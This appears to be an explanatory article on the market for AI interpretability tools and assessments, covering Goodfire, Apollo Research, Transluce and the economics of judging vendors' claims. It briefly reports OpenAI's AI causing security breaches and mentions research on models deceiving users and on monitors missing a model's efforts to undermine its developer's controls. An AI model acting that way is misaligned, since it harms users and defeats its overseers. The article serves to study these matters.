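# Commercial incentives in the market for AI interpretability tools and services

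## What interpretability vendors sell, and who buys it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, as opposed to testing only its inputs and outputs. The field developed in universities and in the research teams of AI developers, the companies that train models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since about 2024, a small group of vendors has also sold software, research contracts and assessments, promising to show customers what a model is computing and, often, to change it. The best documented vendor is Goodfire, a San Francisco company. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion twenty months later.

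An older trade in "explainable AI" was already serving banks and insurers by then. The two trades share a vocabulary and appear in the same market forecasts, but their methods have little in common. A bank that buys explanations of its credit model is one of its vendor's many customers, whereas some of the newer vendors depend on the handful of developers whose models they examine. One of those developers, Anthropic, has invested in Goodfire.

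### The basic techniques

Suppose a shopper tells a retailer's chat assistant that her name is Keiko Mori and she wants her parcel sent to her office. The retailer wants to detect the name before the message goes to any outside company.

The model first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes long lists of numbers called activations, often with thousands of numbers in a list. If the model has identified "Mori" as a surname, the activations should contain some trace of that. To collect them, an engineer needs white-box access, which means access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations as well as its answers.

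A probe is the simplest way to use activations. The engineer takes messages in which someone has already marked the personal data, runs them through the model, saves the activations, and trains a small classifier on them. In its commonest form the classifier computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are numbers that the classifier learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If p for "Mori" passes a threshold that the engineer has chosen, the system masks the word. The obvious alternative is an "LLM judge", a second language model with instructions to read each message and flag personal data. A probe is much cheaper to run, since the first model has computed the activations anyway, but it detects only the property that its training examples illustrate.

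A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labelled examples, to approximate activations as combinations of a few components, called features. It turns the list of activations a into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds an approximation â = Wf + c, where W and c are learned numbers. Training penalises the error ‖a − â‖² and, in the classic version, also the sum of the entries of f, which pushes the network to use few features at a time. Afterwards a person, or more often another language model, reads texts on which a feature is active and names it, for example, "personal names". The name is a guess from those examples and can be wrong or too broad.

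Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The engineer replaces an activation a with a + αd, where d is a feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture-capital firm, describes a demonstration in which Goodfire set the features for celebrities to negative values. The altered model described Brad Pitt only as "a very interesting character", with no mention of his biography or fame.

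The online retailer Rakuten has a working system much like the one in the example. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies built SAE probes, which take an SAE's features as input instead of the raw activations, to find personal data in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents. The task was more complicated than the example. According to a Latent Space podcast episode with Goodfire staff, the probes had to classify single tokens in both English and Japanese, and the engineers were not allowed to train them on real customers' data, so they used synthetic messages and relied on the results carrying over to real ones. Goodfire reports that the results did carry over, and better than with other probes, though the same episode covers why SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations on tasks of this kind.

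### Four products under one name

Vendors use the word "interpretability" for at least four products: an explanation of a decision, the discovery of a fault, a monitor for a running model, and a change to the model itself. A customer who buys one does not automatically get the others.

Lenders were among the first to pay for explanations. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons, so a lender that scores applicants with a machine-learning model needs a way to find them. Scientific customers want explanations so they can learn something the model has picked up and they have not. Prima Mente, a healthcare start-up, built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the loose fragments that circulate in the blood. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), Goodfire analysed the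 model and concluded that it relied mainly on the length of the fragments, a signal whose diagnostic value the existing literature had not covered. Other researchers could test this biomarker by measuring fragment lengths in new patients, but a good result would not prove that the model had been using it.

Fault-finding starts with unwanted behaviour and looks for its cause. Ai2 (2026) gives an example from preference training, the stage at which a developer shows a model better and worse answers to the same request. This training can improve a model overall but weaken a safeguard in a setting no one thought to test. Ai2 is a research institute that publishes its training data and code along with its models, so Goodfire could trace unwanted behaviour back to the training data. The customer receives a diagnosis, and the repair is a separate job.

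A monitor runs continuously, so its cost per message matters a great deal. Rakuten's probes are monitors that filter personal data before its systems pass a message on. A developer can also monitor a model during training to watch for unwanted behavior as it develops.

Products that change a model range from steering, which leaves the weights unchanged, to new ways of training. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the announcement of its latest funding round, Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability to guide reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. SiliconANGLE's report on the same round instead gave the figure in describing the part of Goodfire's platform that monitors finished models. To a buyer, that would mean a product they could install on an existing model without retraining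 it.

The confusion is understandable because one piece of software can serve several of these purposes. Contrary Research lists a use of Ember, Goodfire's first product, that combined monitoring with a change in behaviour. The setup watched for a feature labelled "user is requesting code or programming examples" and, when it became active enough, switched the model to a longer set of instructions about code. A buyer would still want different evidence for each product. An engineer can score a monitor against labelled messages and compare a model before and after a change, but there is often no equally obvious way to score an explanation.

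### The sellers

The older firms, including Fiddler, Arthur, TruEra and Zest AI, mostly explained models without examining their internal workings. One common method estimates how much each input contributed to the output. For a loan applicant, the software varies income, debts and years in the current job one at a time, in many different orders, and averages how far each input moves the score. These averages are called Shapley values. The method works well for a credit model with a few hundred named inputs, but much less well for a language model, because the effect of each word depends on all the others. Zest AI sold lenders the scoring models along with the explanations, while the other three sold software for checking and monitoring models their customers had built.

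Larger platforms have since bought some of the companies in this market. Snowflake, a data-storage company, bought TruEra in 2024. In March 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, bought Weights & Biases, which makes dashboards for model training. Contrary Research counts Weights & Biases among Goodfire's competitors.

The newer firms work on activations. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a hosted service that let any programmer inspect and steer two of Meta's open Llama models. A user could search for features by topic, describe a wanted behaviour and have the software pick the features, or supply two contrasting sets of sample chats and get back the features that distinguished them. Goodfire charged by the token. Its February 2026 funding announcement described a different product, a "model design environment" that its own researchers use and that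 it sets up for a few selected "design partners". Outsiders will find this product harder to evaluate, because only partners Goodfire accepts can use it, whereas anyone with a little money could try Ember on a public model and check whether a feature's effect matched its label.

Goodfire's direct rivals are far smaller. Contrary Research, whose account of them dates from around August 2025, describes three:

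- Tilde released Sieve, a pipeline for applying SAEs, a week before Ember came out. It then turned to infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train.
- Reticular applies SAEs to models of proteins and has steered them to alter structural properties of the predicted protein.
- Wisent skips large SAEs. It derives filters from small sets of contrasting examples, which takes minutes and gives a shallower picture of the model.

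Two more firms train models themselves. Guide Labs trains language models designed to be interpretable from the start, and Leap Labs trains models on scientific data and then interprets them to look for new findings. Small start-ups change course quickly, so it is uncertain how many of these five still sell the same thing in late 2026. Goodfire's position is clear enough, since it agreed to new work with OpenAI in November.

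Transluce, a nonprofit, offers a tool called Docent for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site and review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Much of this work analyses what models do, so it falls partly outside interpretability in the strict sense, but it competes for the same customers' attention. Commercial vendors also face free alternatives. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and probes, holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. In November 2026 it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, and its collections include sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 3 models.

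### The buyers

The need for white-box access largely determines who can be a customer. A company that rents a closed model over the internet sees only the model's outputs, so a vendor can't train a probe on that model unless its developer cooperates. That leaves model developers, and organisations that run their own models or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Frontier AI developers have the least obvious need to buy interpretability tools and services, because they already employ interpretability researchers. Vendors recruit from these teams. McGrath founded DeepMind's, according to Deng's *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024), and Goodfire also lists founding members of OpenAI's interpretability effort among its staff. OpenAI's leaders still spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition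 of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named Goodfire, Transluce and two other evaluation groups, Apollo Research and METR, as its first embedded assessors, meaning outside staff who work inside a developer under agreed terms of access and publication. Goodfire's role looks different from the others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description, which says Goodfire's researchers will use its platform for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said this seemed a lot like contract work. The four-part division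 above gives his view some support, since OpenAI is getting fault-finding and monitoring for its own use, and the public learns the results after OpenAI does.

It is hard to tell how many other frontier developers buy from vendors. Contrary Research wrote that Ember supported internal evaluation at several of them, but did not name any.

Companies that adapt open models have a more straightforward reason to buy. Rakuten had a specific task and a legal and commercial reason to get it right. It also had its own engineers, some of whom co-wrote the write-up with Goodfire, but few companies in its position are likely to employ interpretability specialists. Some companies do the work without a vendor. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models for other businesses, applied the Jacobian Lens to two Chinese open models itself. This tool, from Anthropic's researchers, shows which words a model is likely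 to write before it writes them. Vendors can also charge for working with very large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, which takes far more computing and engineering than working with the small models used in most academic research.

Scientific organisations form the third group. The nonprofit Arc Institute built Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Goodfire trained an SAE on one of its layers and found features that matched known parts of the genome, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic's medical AI team on other genomics models. Customers like these have experts in biology and in machine learning, so they can check a claimed finding against established knowledge of the genome, whereas a retailer has no comparable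 reference for checking findings about its chatbot.

Regulated firms, mostly banks and insurers, are still the main market for the older explainability products. Large banks employ staff who validate models independently of the people who built them. These validators are mostly experts in statistical models of credit and risk, and only some of that expertise applies to the internals of a language model.

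### Funding

Goodfire's fundraising gives some measure of how fast investors' interest has grown. The company, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter), raised $7 million in August 2024 in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. It raised another $50 million in April 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026, B Capital led a $150 million round at a $1.25 billion valuation, bringing the total to $207 million in eighteen months. The February round appears to be the latest, though OpenAI's interest in buying the company for more than $5 billion suggests that its price has risen since. None of the three announcements gives a revenue figure, so they reflect investors' expectations and provide little evidence of what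 customers pay.

Nobody else in the field comes close. Contrary Research puts Tilde's funding at $8 million and Wisent's at between £250,000 and £500,000.

The same profile values the market for explainable AI at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030. These figures are an unreliable guide to interpretability because they come without a breakdown, from a firm that invests in start-ups, and include fairness audits and compliance software. The profile also contains errors. It dates Goodfire's first partnerships to before 2024, although the company did not exist then, and gives the top fine under the EU's AI Act as €20 million, when the Act allows €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the second-best-funded specialist firm it profiles had raised $8 million in total, very little of the $10 billion can have come from work on the insides of models.

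## Why buyers struggle to tell a good result from a bad one

A company that hires an interpretability vendor often cannot tell afterwards whether it got what it paid for. Economists have studied markets with this problem since 1970, mostly with used cars, doctors and repair shops in mind. Their models help explain when such a market works and when bad products push out good ones. The models describe incentives, but they can't show that any particular vendor has acted on them.

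### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as shirts, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge reliably even after use. Car repair is a typical example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the mechanic had to replace the part.

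Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists now use the term "credence good" in two senses. In the first, buyers can see the outcome but don't know what they needed, as when a car owner pays for a repair. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't see whether they got it, as when a shopper wants tuna caught without harming dolphins.

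An interpretability vendor can solve a buyer's problem without showing that its diagnosis was right. Suppose a model starts giving dangerous advice, a vendor traces the advice to a batch of training examples, and the advice stops after the developer retrains the model without them. The developer still doesn't know whether those examples were the cause, because retraining might have fixed the problem even with them left in. It also doesn't know whether a cheap keyword search would have found the same examples.

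A customer who buys an explanation of why a model gave some output usually has no known right answer to compare it with. The model learned its rules in training, so nobody wrote them down, and a customer who already had the answer would not need the vendor. If a vendor labels a feature "anxious user", the customer can read texts on which the feature is active and agree that the label fits. But the feature might be responding to short sentences, which anxious people happened to write in those texts. Steering, which means turning the feature up or down and observing how the model's behaviour changes, is a stronger check, but more than one account of the feature may predict the same change. Researchers can create a known right answer by training a hidden behaviour into a model, though a tool that finds a planted behaviour may miss one that arose by itself.

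Monitors are closer to experience goods, because an engineer can score them against labelled messages. But using a monitor is not enough to judge it, because the names it misses go unnoticed unless someone checks for them.

### How useless tools can drive out working ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so both sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

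In one version of Akerlof's used-car model, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers can't see it before they buy. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is at most p/2, and the average car is worth at most 0.75p to a buyer. Because this is less than the price at any p, no cars change hands, even though each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

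Interpretability tools could meet the same fate. Suppose a working tool is worth $1 million to a buyer and costs its vendor $0.5 million to supply, while a useless tool is worth nothing and costs almost nothing. One vendor in three has a working tool, and buyers can't tell which. A tool picked at random is then worth

1/3 × $1 million + 2/3 × $0 ≈ $0.33 million

Buyers will pay no more than this, so a vendor with a working tool would lose about $0.17 million on every sale. Vendors with working tools therefore leave the market, and once buyers realise that only useless tools remain, they pay nothing.

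Now add a test that working tools pass 90% of the time and useless ones 20% of the time. Each vendor takes it once and the result is public. The chance that a tool works, given that it passed, is

(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 0.300 / 0.433 ≈ 0.69

Passing the test therefore raises a tool's expected value to about $0.69 million, comfortably above the cost of supply. Working tools can then sell at a profit, even though almost a third of the tools that pass are useless.

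Then let each vendor run five independent tests in private and publish only the best result. A working tool will almost certainly pass at least one of them (1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999). A useless tool will pass at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. The calculation becomes

(1/3 × 0.99999) / (1/3 × 0.99999 + 2/3 × 0.672) ≈ 0.43

A published pass is now worth about $0.43 million, which is less than it costs to supply a working tool, so the market fails again even though the tests are as accurate as before.

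| Private tests per vendor | Working tools with a pass to publish | Useless tools with a pass to publish | Value of a published pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | $0.69 million |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | $0.58 million |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | $0.51 million |
| 4 | 99.99% | 59% | $0.46 million |
| 5 | 99.999% | 67% | $0.43 million |

The market barely survives when vendors make three private attempts, and it fails when they make four. All of the harm comes from vendors choosing which results to publish. If they published all five, a buyer could require at least four passes. About 92% of working tools would meet that standard, compared with fewer than 1% of useless ones, and a tool that met it would be worth about $0.99 million.

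The example assumes that the five tests are independent. If they all measure much the same thing, a useless tool that fails one will probably fail the rest, and publishing only the best result does less damage. The example also assumes that buyers know what vendors are doing. Buyers who think each vendor ran a single test will keep paying up to $0.69 million for tools worth $0.43 million on average, more than half of them useless. In a young market with inexperienced customers, overpaying seems more likely than a collapse, and harder to notice from outside because sales would look healthy.

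Akerlof also explained why a good vendor can't easily fix the problem alone. When buyers judge every seller by the average, most of the reward for good work goes to sellers as a group. A vendor that spends an extra month checking its explanations improves the reputation of interpretability in general, so its less careful rivals benefit too.

### Why silence should count against a vendor

Buyers can defend against selective publication by assuming the worst about anything a vendor leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer should assume that the missing facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar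 result the same year.

Suppose vendors' scores on some test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every vendor knows its own score, and buyers know this. If no vendor publishes, buyers assume each one scores 50, so any vendor above 50 gains by publishing. The vendors that haven't published now average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too, and the process continues until only the worst vendor has no reason to publish.

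In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that the process stops early if buyers can't tell whether a seller has any information to disclose. Suppose half the vendors never took the test and have no way to prove it. Vendors that scored below about 41 can now hide among them, because that is the score buyers will assume for a silent vendor:

(0.5 × 50 + 0.207 × 20.7) / (0.5 + 0.207) ≈ 41.4

The untested half of vendors has an average quality of 50. Another 20.7% of all vendors (41.4% of the tested half) hide their scores, which average 20.7. Buyers can't tell these two groups apart, so they treat a vendor hiding a score of 10 as if it had scored 41, the average across both groups.

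Interpretability customers are usually in the position Dye described, unable to tell whether a seller is withholding a result or doesn't have one. Suppose a vendor reports that its SAE probe beats an LLM judge but gives no comparison with a probe on raw activations. The vendor may have run that comparison and found that its probe did worse, but it may equally have run out of time or signed a contract that keeps the result private. Buyers notice when a used-car advertisement omits the mileage because every car has one, but there is no set of results that every interpretability tool must have. Asking the vendor in writing whether it ran the comparison helps somewhat, because a false answer may be fraud, whereas leaving out a bad result is easy. A refusal to answer is therefore a worse sign than an omission.

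### When the vendor doesn't know either

This assumes that the vendor knows whether its tool works. In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) doubted that sellers of computer security know this. He sorted markets by who has enough information. If only the seller does, the result is Akerlof's market for lemons. If only the buyer does, the market resembles insurance, where applicants know more about their own risks than the insurer. If neither does, they trade in what he called silver bullets, products that people present as effective with no rational way to support the claim.

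Grigg's main example is a burglar alarm. Its owner can check that it sets, resets and beeps, but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would reveal little, because the next burglar may be more skilled or try another window. Grigg also quotes a puzzle from the security researcher Gene Spafford about a box with a light that is supposed to come on when a unicorn is in the room. Nobody can show that the box works without a unicorn to test it on.

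A vendor selling a detector for hidden goals in AI models would face Spafford's puzzle if it had no confirmed case to test the detector on. Explanations raise a milder form of the puzzle, because the vendor's staff, like the buyer, have no correct names to check an SAE's feature names against. The staff may be sincere and still be wrong, in which case penalties for lying would not help the buyer.

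Grigg's point about burglars, who study alarms in order to beat them, applies less well here because most models do not act to defeat the tool that examines them. It applies better if a developer uses a probe's output as a training signal, since training may then favour whatever the probe fails to detect.

According to Grigg, buyers in such a market choose mainly to avoid blame. A company that suffers a security breach loses money directly, but the bad publicity can cost more, especially if rivals can point to a product it failed to buy. Each company therefore buys what the others have, and the shared list of products becomes "best practice". Dropping a product from the list is risky even if nobody knows whether it works. An AI developer could likewise hire an interpretability vendor to avoid looking careless, in which case a growing customer list would be weak evidence that the vendor's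 tools work.

Grigg admitted that his case against informed sellers was anecdotal. In Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), he discussed a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how many incidents it had suffered. He conceded that the survey could not settle his disagreement with the lemons view, because it showed that buyers were uninformed but not whether sellers were too. Interpretability vendors probably fall between the two models. Unlike buyers, they know how many comparisons they ran and which ones they lost, but they may not know whether a given explanation is true.

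### How effort moves to what buyers can measure

A vendor that hides nothing can still disappoint its customers by concentrating on what they reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose jobs have several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. In their best-known example, opponents of a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores argued that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise produce more items but of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

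In a simplified version of the model, a vendor divides its effort between improving a benchmark score (t₁) and making sure its explanations are correct (t₂). Customers can see only the score, so they pay for that, and the vendor chooses its efforts to maximise

αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where α is the reward per unit of measured progress and C is the cost of its total effort. An hour spent on correctness costs as much as an hour spent on the score and earns nothing, so a vendor that cares only about money will spend no time on it. Raising α doesn't help. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed fee, which works if people will do a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus.

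For a customer, this suggests paying for a monitor by results and for an explanation by the day. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that the two don't compete for the same person's time. A vendor could follow this advice by having its explanations checked by separate staff who get no credit for benchmark results.

The model also applies to whether firms use employees or outside contractors. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when parts of the job were hard to measure. Frontier AI developers employ their own interpretability researchers, which fits the model, but the need to keep model weights secret explains this at least as well.

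### What would weaken the argument

Repeat purchases give vendors a reason to be honest. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers maintain quality because they expect future sales to be profitable. In the worked example above, a vendor that charges $0.69 million earns $0.19 million on an honest sale and could save $0.5 million by supplying a useless tool once. The prospect of three more sales would be enough to keep the vendor honest if the customer were sure to find out and leave, but it would take eleven more sales if the customer had only a one in four chance of ever finding out.

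Reputation does less for credence goods than for experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 936 participants played sellers and customers under sixteen sets of rules. Sellers knew what each customer needed and could supply too little or, under some rules, charge for more than they had supplied. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to the efficiency of the market. Earlier experiments by Steffen Huck and others, which Dulleck and colleagues review, found that reputation did raise efficiency for experience goods. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers who were free to supply too little often did. Liability, which obliged sellers to provide something good enough to solve the customer's problem, was by far the most effective rule.

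If these results carry over to companies, a vendor's reputation should be a better guide to the quality of its monitors than to that of its explanations. Liability also protects buyers of monitors better than buyers of explanations. A contract can promise that a probe will catch 95% of the names in an agreed set of messages, and either side can check this by counting, but a promise that an explanation is true is worth little if neither side could prove a breach.

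A more serious objection is that some buyers are experts. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ in health or attitudes, but the gap is what one would expect if surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to patients who can question them. Frontier developers, and scientific customers such as the Arc Institute, have staff who can question an interpretability vendor in the same way.

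Dulleck and Kerschbamer also describe a safeguard for patients without such knowledge. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies, so that the person who prescribes a drug doesn't profit from selling it. A company could similarly hire one vendor to find a fault in its model and another to repair it. This would cost more, since both vendors would need white-box access and time to learn how the model works.

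Buyers have the least trouble judging a tool when they can test it on a task of their own. A retailer that tries every tool on a thousand held-back labelled messages can largely judge how useful each one is before buying, and it can ignore whatever the vendors chose to publish. Success on the test doesn't show that the vendor's explanation of the model is true, though a retailer that only wants to filter out names doesn't need the explanation. One customer's tests help other customers much less. OpenAI can test Goodfire's work on its own training runs, but a bank that reads about the deal learns little about whether an explanation of the bank's own model would be right.

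## How vendors earn money, and what each source of revenue rewards

Goodfire has charged by the token, by the seat and by the research project. Its prices vary so much that one large project can bring in more than years of small subscriptions. Interpretability vendors also take money from investors, and some assess models for the developers that trained them. Each of these arrangements makes some findings more valuable to the vendor than others. For most of these arrangements, there is little public evidence about whether this has ever changed a published result.

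### Tokens and seats

In 2025, according to Contrary Research, Ember cost $0.35 per million tokens with the smaller of its two Llama models and $1.90 with the larger. Each organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran the larger model at that limit day and night for a year would have paid

50,000 tokens × 525,600 minutes × $1.90 / 1,000,000 ≈ $50,000

Few customers would have come close to this, so Goodfire could hardly have built a large business on Ember at those limits, though it may have agreed to higher limits for bigger customers.

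Charging by the token rewards volume. The customer pays the same for a token whether or not the label on a feature is right, so the vendor gains by suggesting many uses. Goodfire's examples for Ember ranged from sorting tweets by sarcasm to classifying financial news. The vendor also gains by keeping customers on its own servers, because a retailer that trained a probe and then ran it in-house would stop paying.

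Sales would suffer most if researchers found that an ordinary written prompt does the same job as steering. Anyone with an Ember account could check this, which makes metered access the easiest of these products for outsiders to test. More than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon in November 2024, a month before Ember's launch. There is less evidence from paying customers. Contrary Research names Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early users and reports benefits such as faster audits for personal data, but gives no figures.

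It is unclear whether Goodfire still sells Ember. The company's February 2026 funding announcement describes its platform at length without mentioning Ember. In April 2026, Goodfire launched Silico, a platform on which an AI agent plans and runs machine-learning experiments over long periods. Silico began as an internal tool. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 per seat per month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam.

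| Product | Price | What one customer would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ember, smaller model | $0.35 per million tokens | Up to about $9,200 a year at the 2025 limit |
| Ember, larger model | $1.90 per million tokens | Up to about $50,000 a year at the 2025 limit |
| Silico | $1,000 per seat per month | $12,000 a year for each user |
| Custom research | Negotiated | $1 million or more for a large project |

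When a vendor charges per seat, it earns the same however much the customer uses the product, so its income depends on renewals. The most useful selling point is that people can get good results without years of interpretability experience. The podcast presents Silico in much this way, as access to Goodfire's expertise in choosing and running experiments. This attracts the customers least able to tell when the agent has gone wrong. A researcher who receives a plausible finding every week may keep renewing without learning how many were false. Sales would suffer if someone showed that many of the findings were false, or that a general-purpose coding agent did as well for less.

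Goodfire also plans discounts and grants for safety researchers, who are among the people best qualified to find faults in Silico. This support would make it cheaper for them to look for faults, but it would also give them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, told his audience that he intended to apply for a grant.

### Custom research

Goodfire's engineers carry out its research projects alongside the customer's staff. These projects "can easily reach 7 figures", according to The Cognitive Revolution. A $1 million project brings in as much as 83 Silico seats do in a year. The customer pays mainly for skilled people's time, an arrangement close to the fixed fee that is best in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when quality is hard to measure. The vendor therefore has little financial reason to exaggerate during a project, because its fee is already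 agreed.

The need to win the next project pushes vendors toward striking results, which they can use to attract new customers as well as bill to the current one. Suppose a hospital pays to learn what its diagnostic model relies on, and the answer turns out to be the patient's age. That finding is valuable to the hospital, which can stop trusting the model, but it would be a much weaker advertisement than a new biomarker. In its funding announcement, Goodfire leads with its Alzheimer's finding and its hallucination result, and names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners.

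There is some direct evidence that publicity brings in customers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that a couple of Goodfire's first large customers discovered the company through its founders' appearance on the same podcast in August 2024. The host has an interest in saying so, but he was in a position to know, and the story is plausible for a company that was then two months old. It shows that attention is worth money to a vendor, but not that Goodfire exaggerated anything to get it.

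Choosing customers skews a vendor's published record much as choosing results does. Goodfire says it works "deeply and selectively" with teams whose systems are high-stakes or close to the frontier. A small company has good reasons to be selective, but if it accepts the projects that look most promising, its published successes will overstate what the next customer can expect, even if all of them are true.

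Frontier developers are difficult customers for this kind of work. There are only a handful of them, each would probably want exclusive use of a valuable technique, and they employ people who could copy it. They are also reluctant to give outsiders access to their training systems, which contain many of their secrets. A vendor that depended on one or two of them would have little bargaining power and could lose much of its income if one left. A vendor with many smaller customers is freer to report bad news to any one of them.

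### Assessing a developer's models

Assessment is different because the customer is often not the most important reader of the result. A developer may want to know about a fault in its model without its competitors, regulators or users finding out. An assessor that hopes for more work has a reason to consider those wishes, but it also has a reason to resist them, because people may not trust its next report if it clears a model shortly before a public disaster.

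It isn't clear what, if anything, OpenAI pays Goodfire for the work it announced in November, which Mowshowitz thought looked like contract work. Assessors also need access, which the developer controls, so even an assessor that accepts no money can't do the work if the developer refuses. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive.

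Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people or work against them, provides the best available test of whether this dependence stops assessors from speaking out. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Less than three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

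So an assessor can publicly criticise a developer while still working there. That counts against the cruder version of the theory, that assessors never offend developers who give them access. But complaining about access is easier than reporting a dangerous model. A complaint about access protects Apollo from blame if the assessment misses something, and it supports a request for wider access next time. Apollo had already argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), on the grounds that tests of a finished model come too late to catch incidents during its development.

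That argument also increases demand for what Apollo provides, but it may well be right. A model can cause harm inside a company long before its release, and some risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Readers can check reasons like these without trusting Apollo's motives, which is much harder with a finding based on confidential transcripts.

### Firms that assess models and sell tools

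Apollo also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. One of the four questions in its OpenAI pilot is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its developer's controls. If Apollo finds that OpenAI could miss such reasoning, companies will have more reason to buy monitoring tools, including Watcher. But if Apollo hopes to sell Watcher to OpenAI, it has a reason to soften its criticism. An outsider who suspects bias therefore can't tell which way to correct for it.

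There is no evidence that Watcher has influenced any of Apollo's findings, and the four months are far from over. The "Try Watcher" banner on the pilot announcement also appears on Apollo's September post, so it seems to be ordinary site-wide advertising.

Other assessors are in the same position as Apollo. Transluce, another of OpenAI's four, offers a tool called Docent. Goodfire will use its own platform in its work at OpenAI, so the assessment will also demonstrate the platform at length to researchers who might later want it. The market is small enough that one assessor can be another's customer, and Apollo was an early user of Goodfire's Ember.

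Letting the same company sell monitoring tools and assess developers has a practical advantage. People who build monitors know where monitors fail, and an assessor that had to buy its tools elsewhere might do worse work. OpenAI's rules for the assessments include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which may partly address the conflict of interest. A stricter rule would bar an assessor from selling a developer any product that its own report recommends, at least for a year or two.

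### Nonprofit assessors

Nonprofits face fewer of these incentives. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for their six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. Transluce could still lose a second, broader assessment, which the two organisations intend to carry out in early 2027 but have not settled in detail. OpenAI will be deciding how much access to grant for that assessment at about the time Transluce writes up the pilot.

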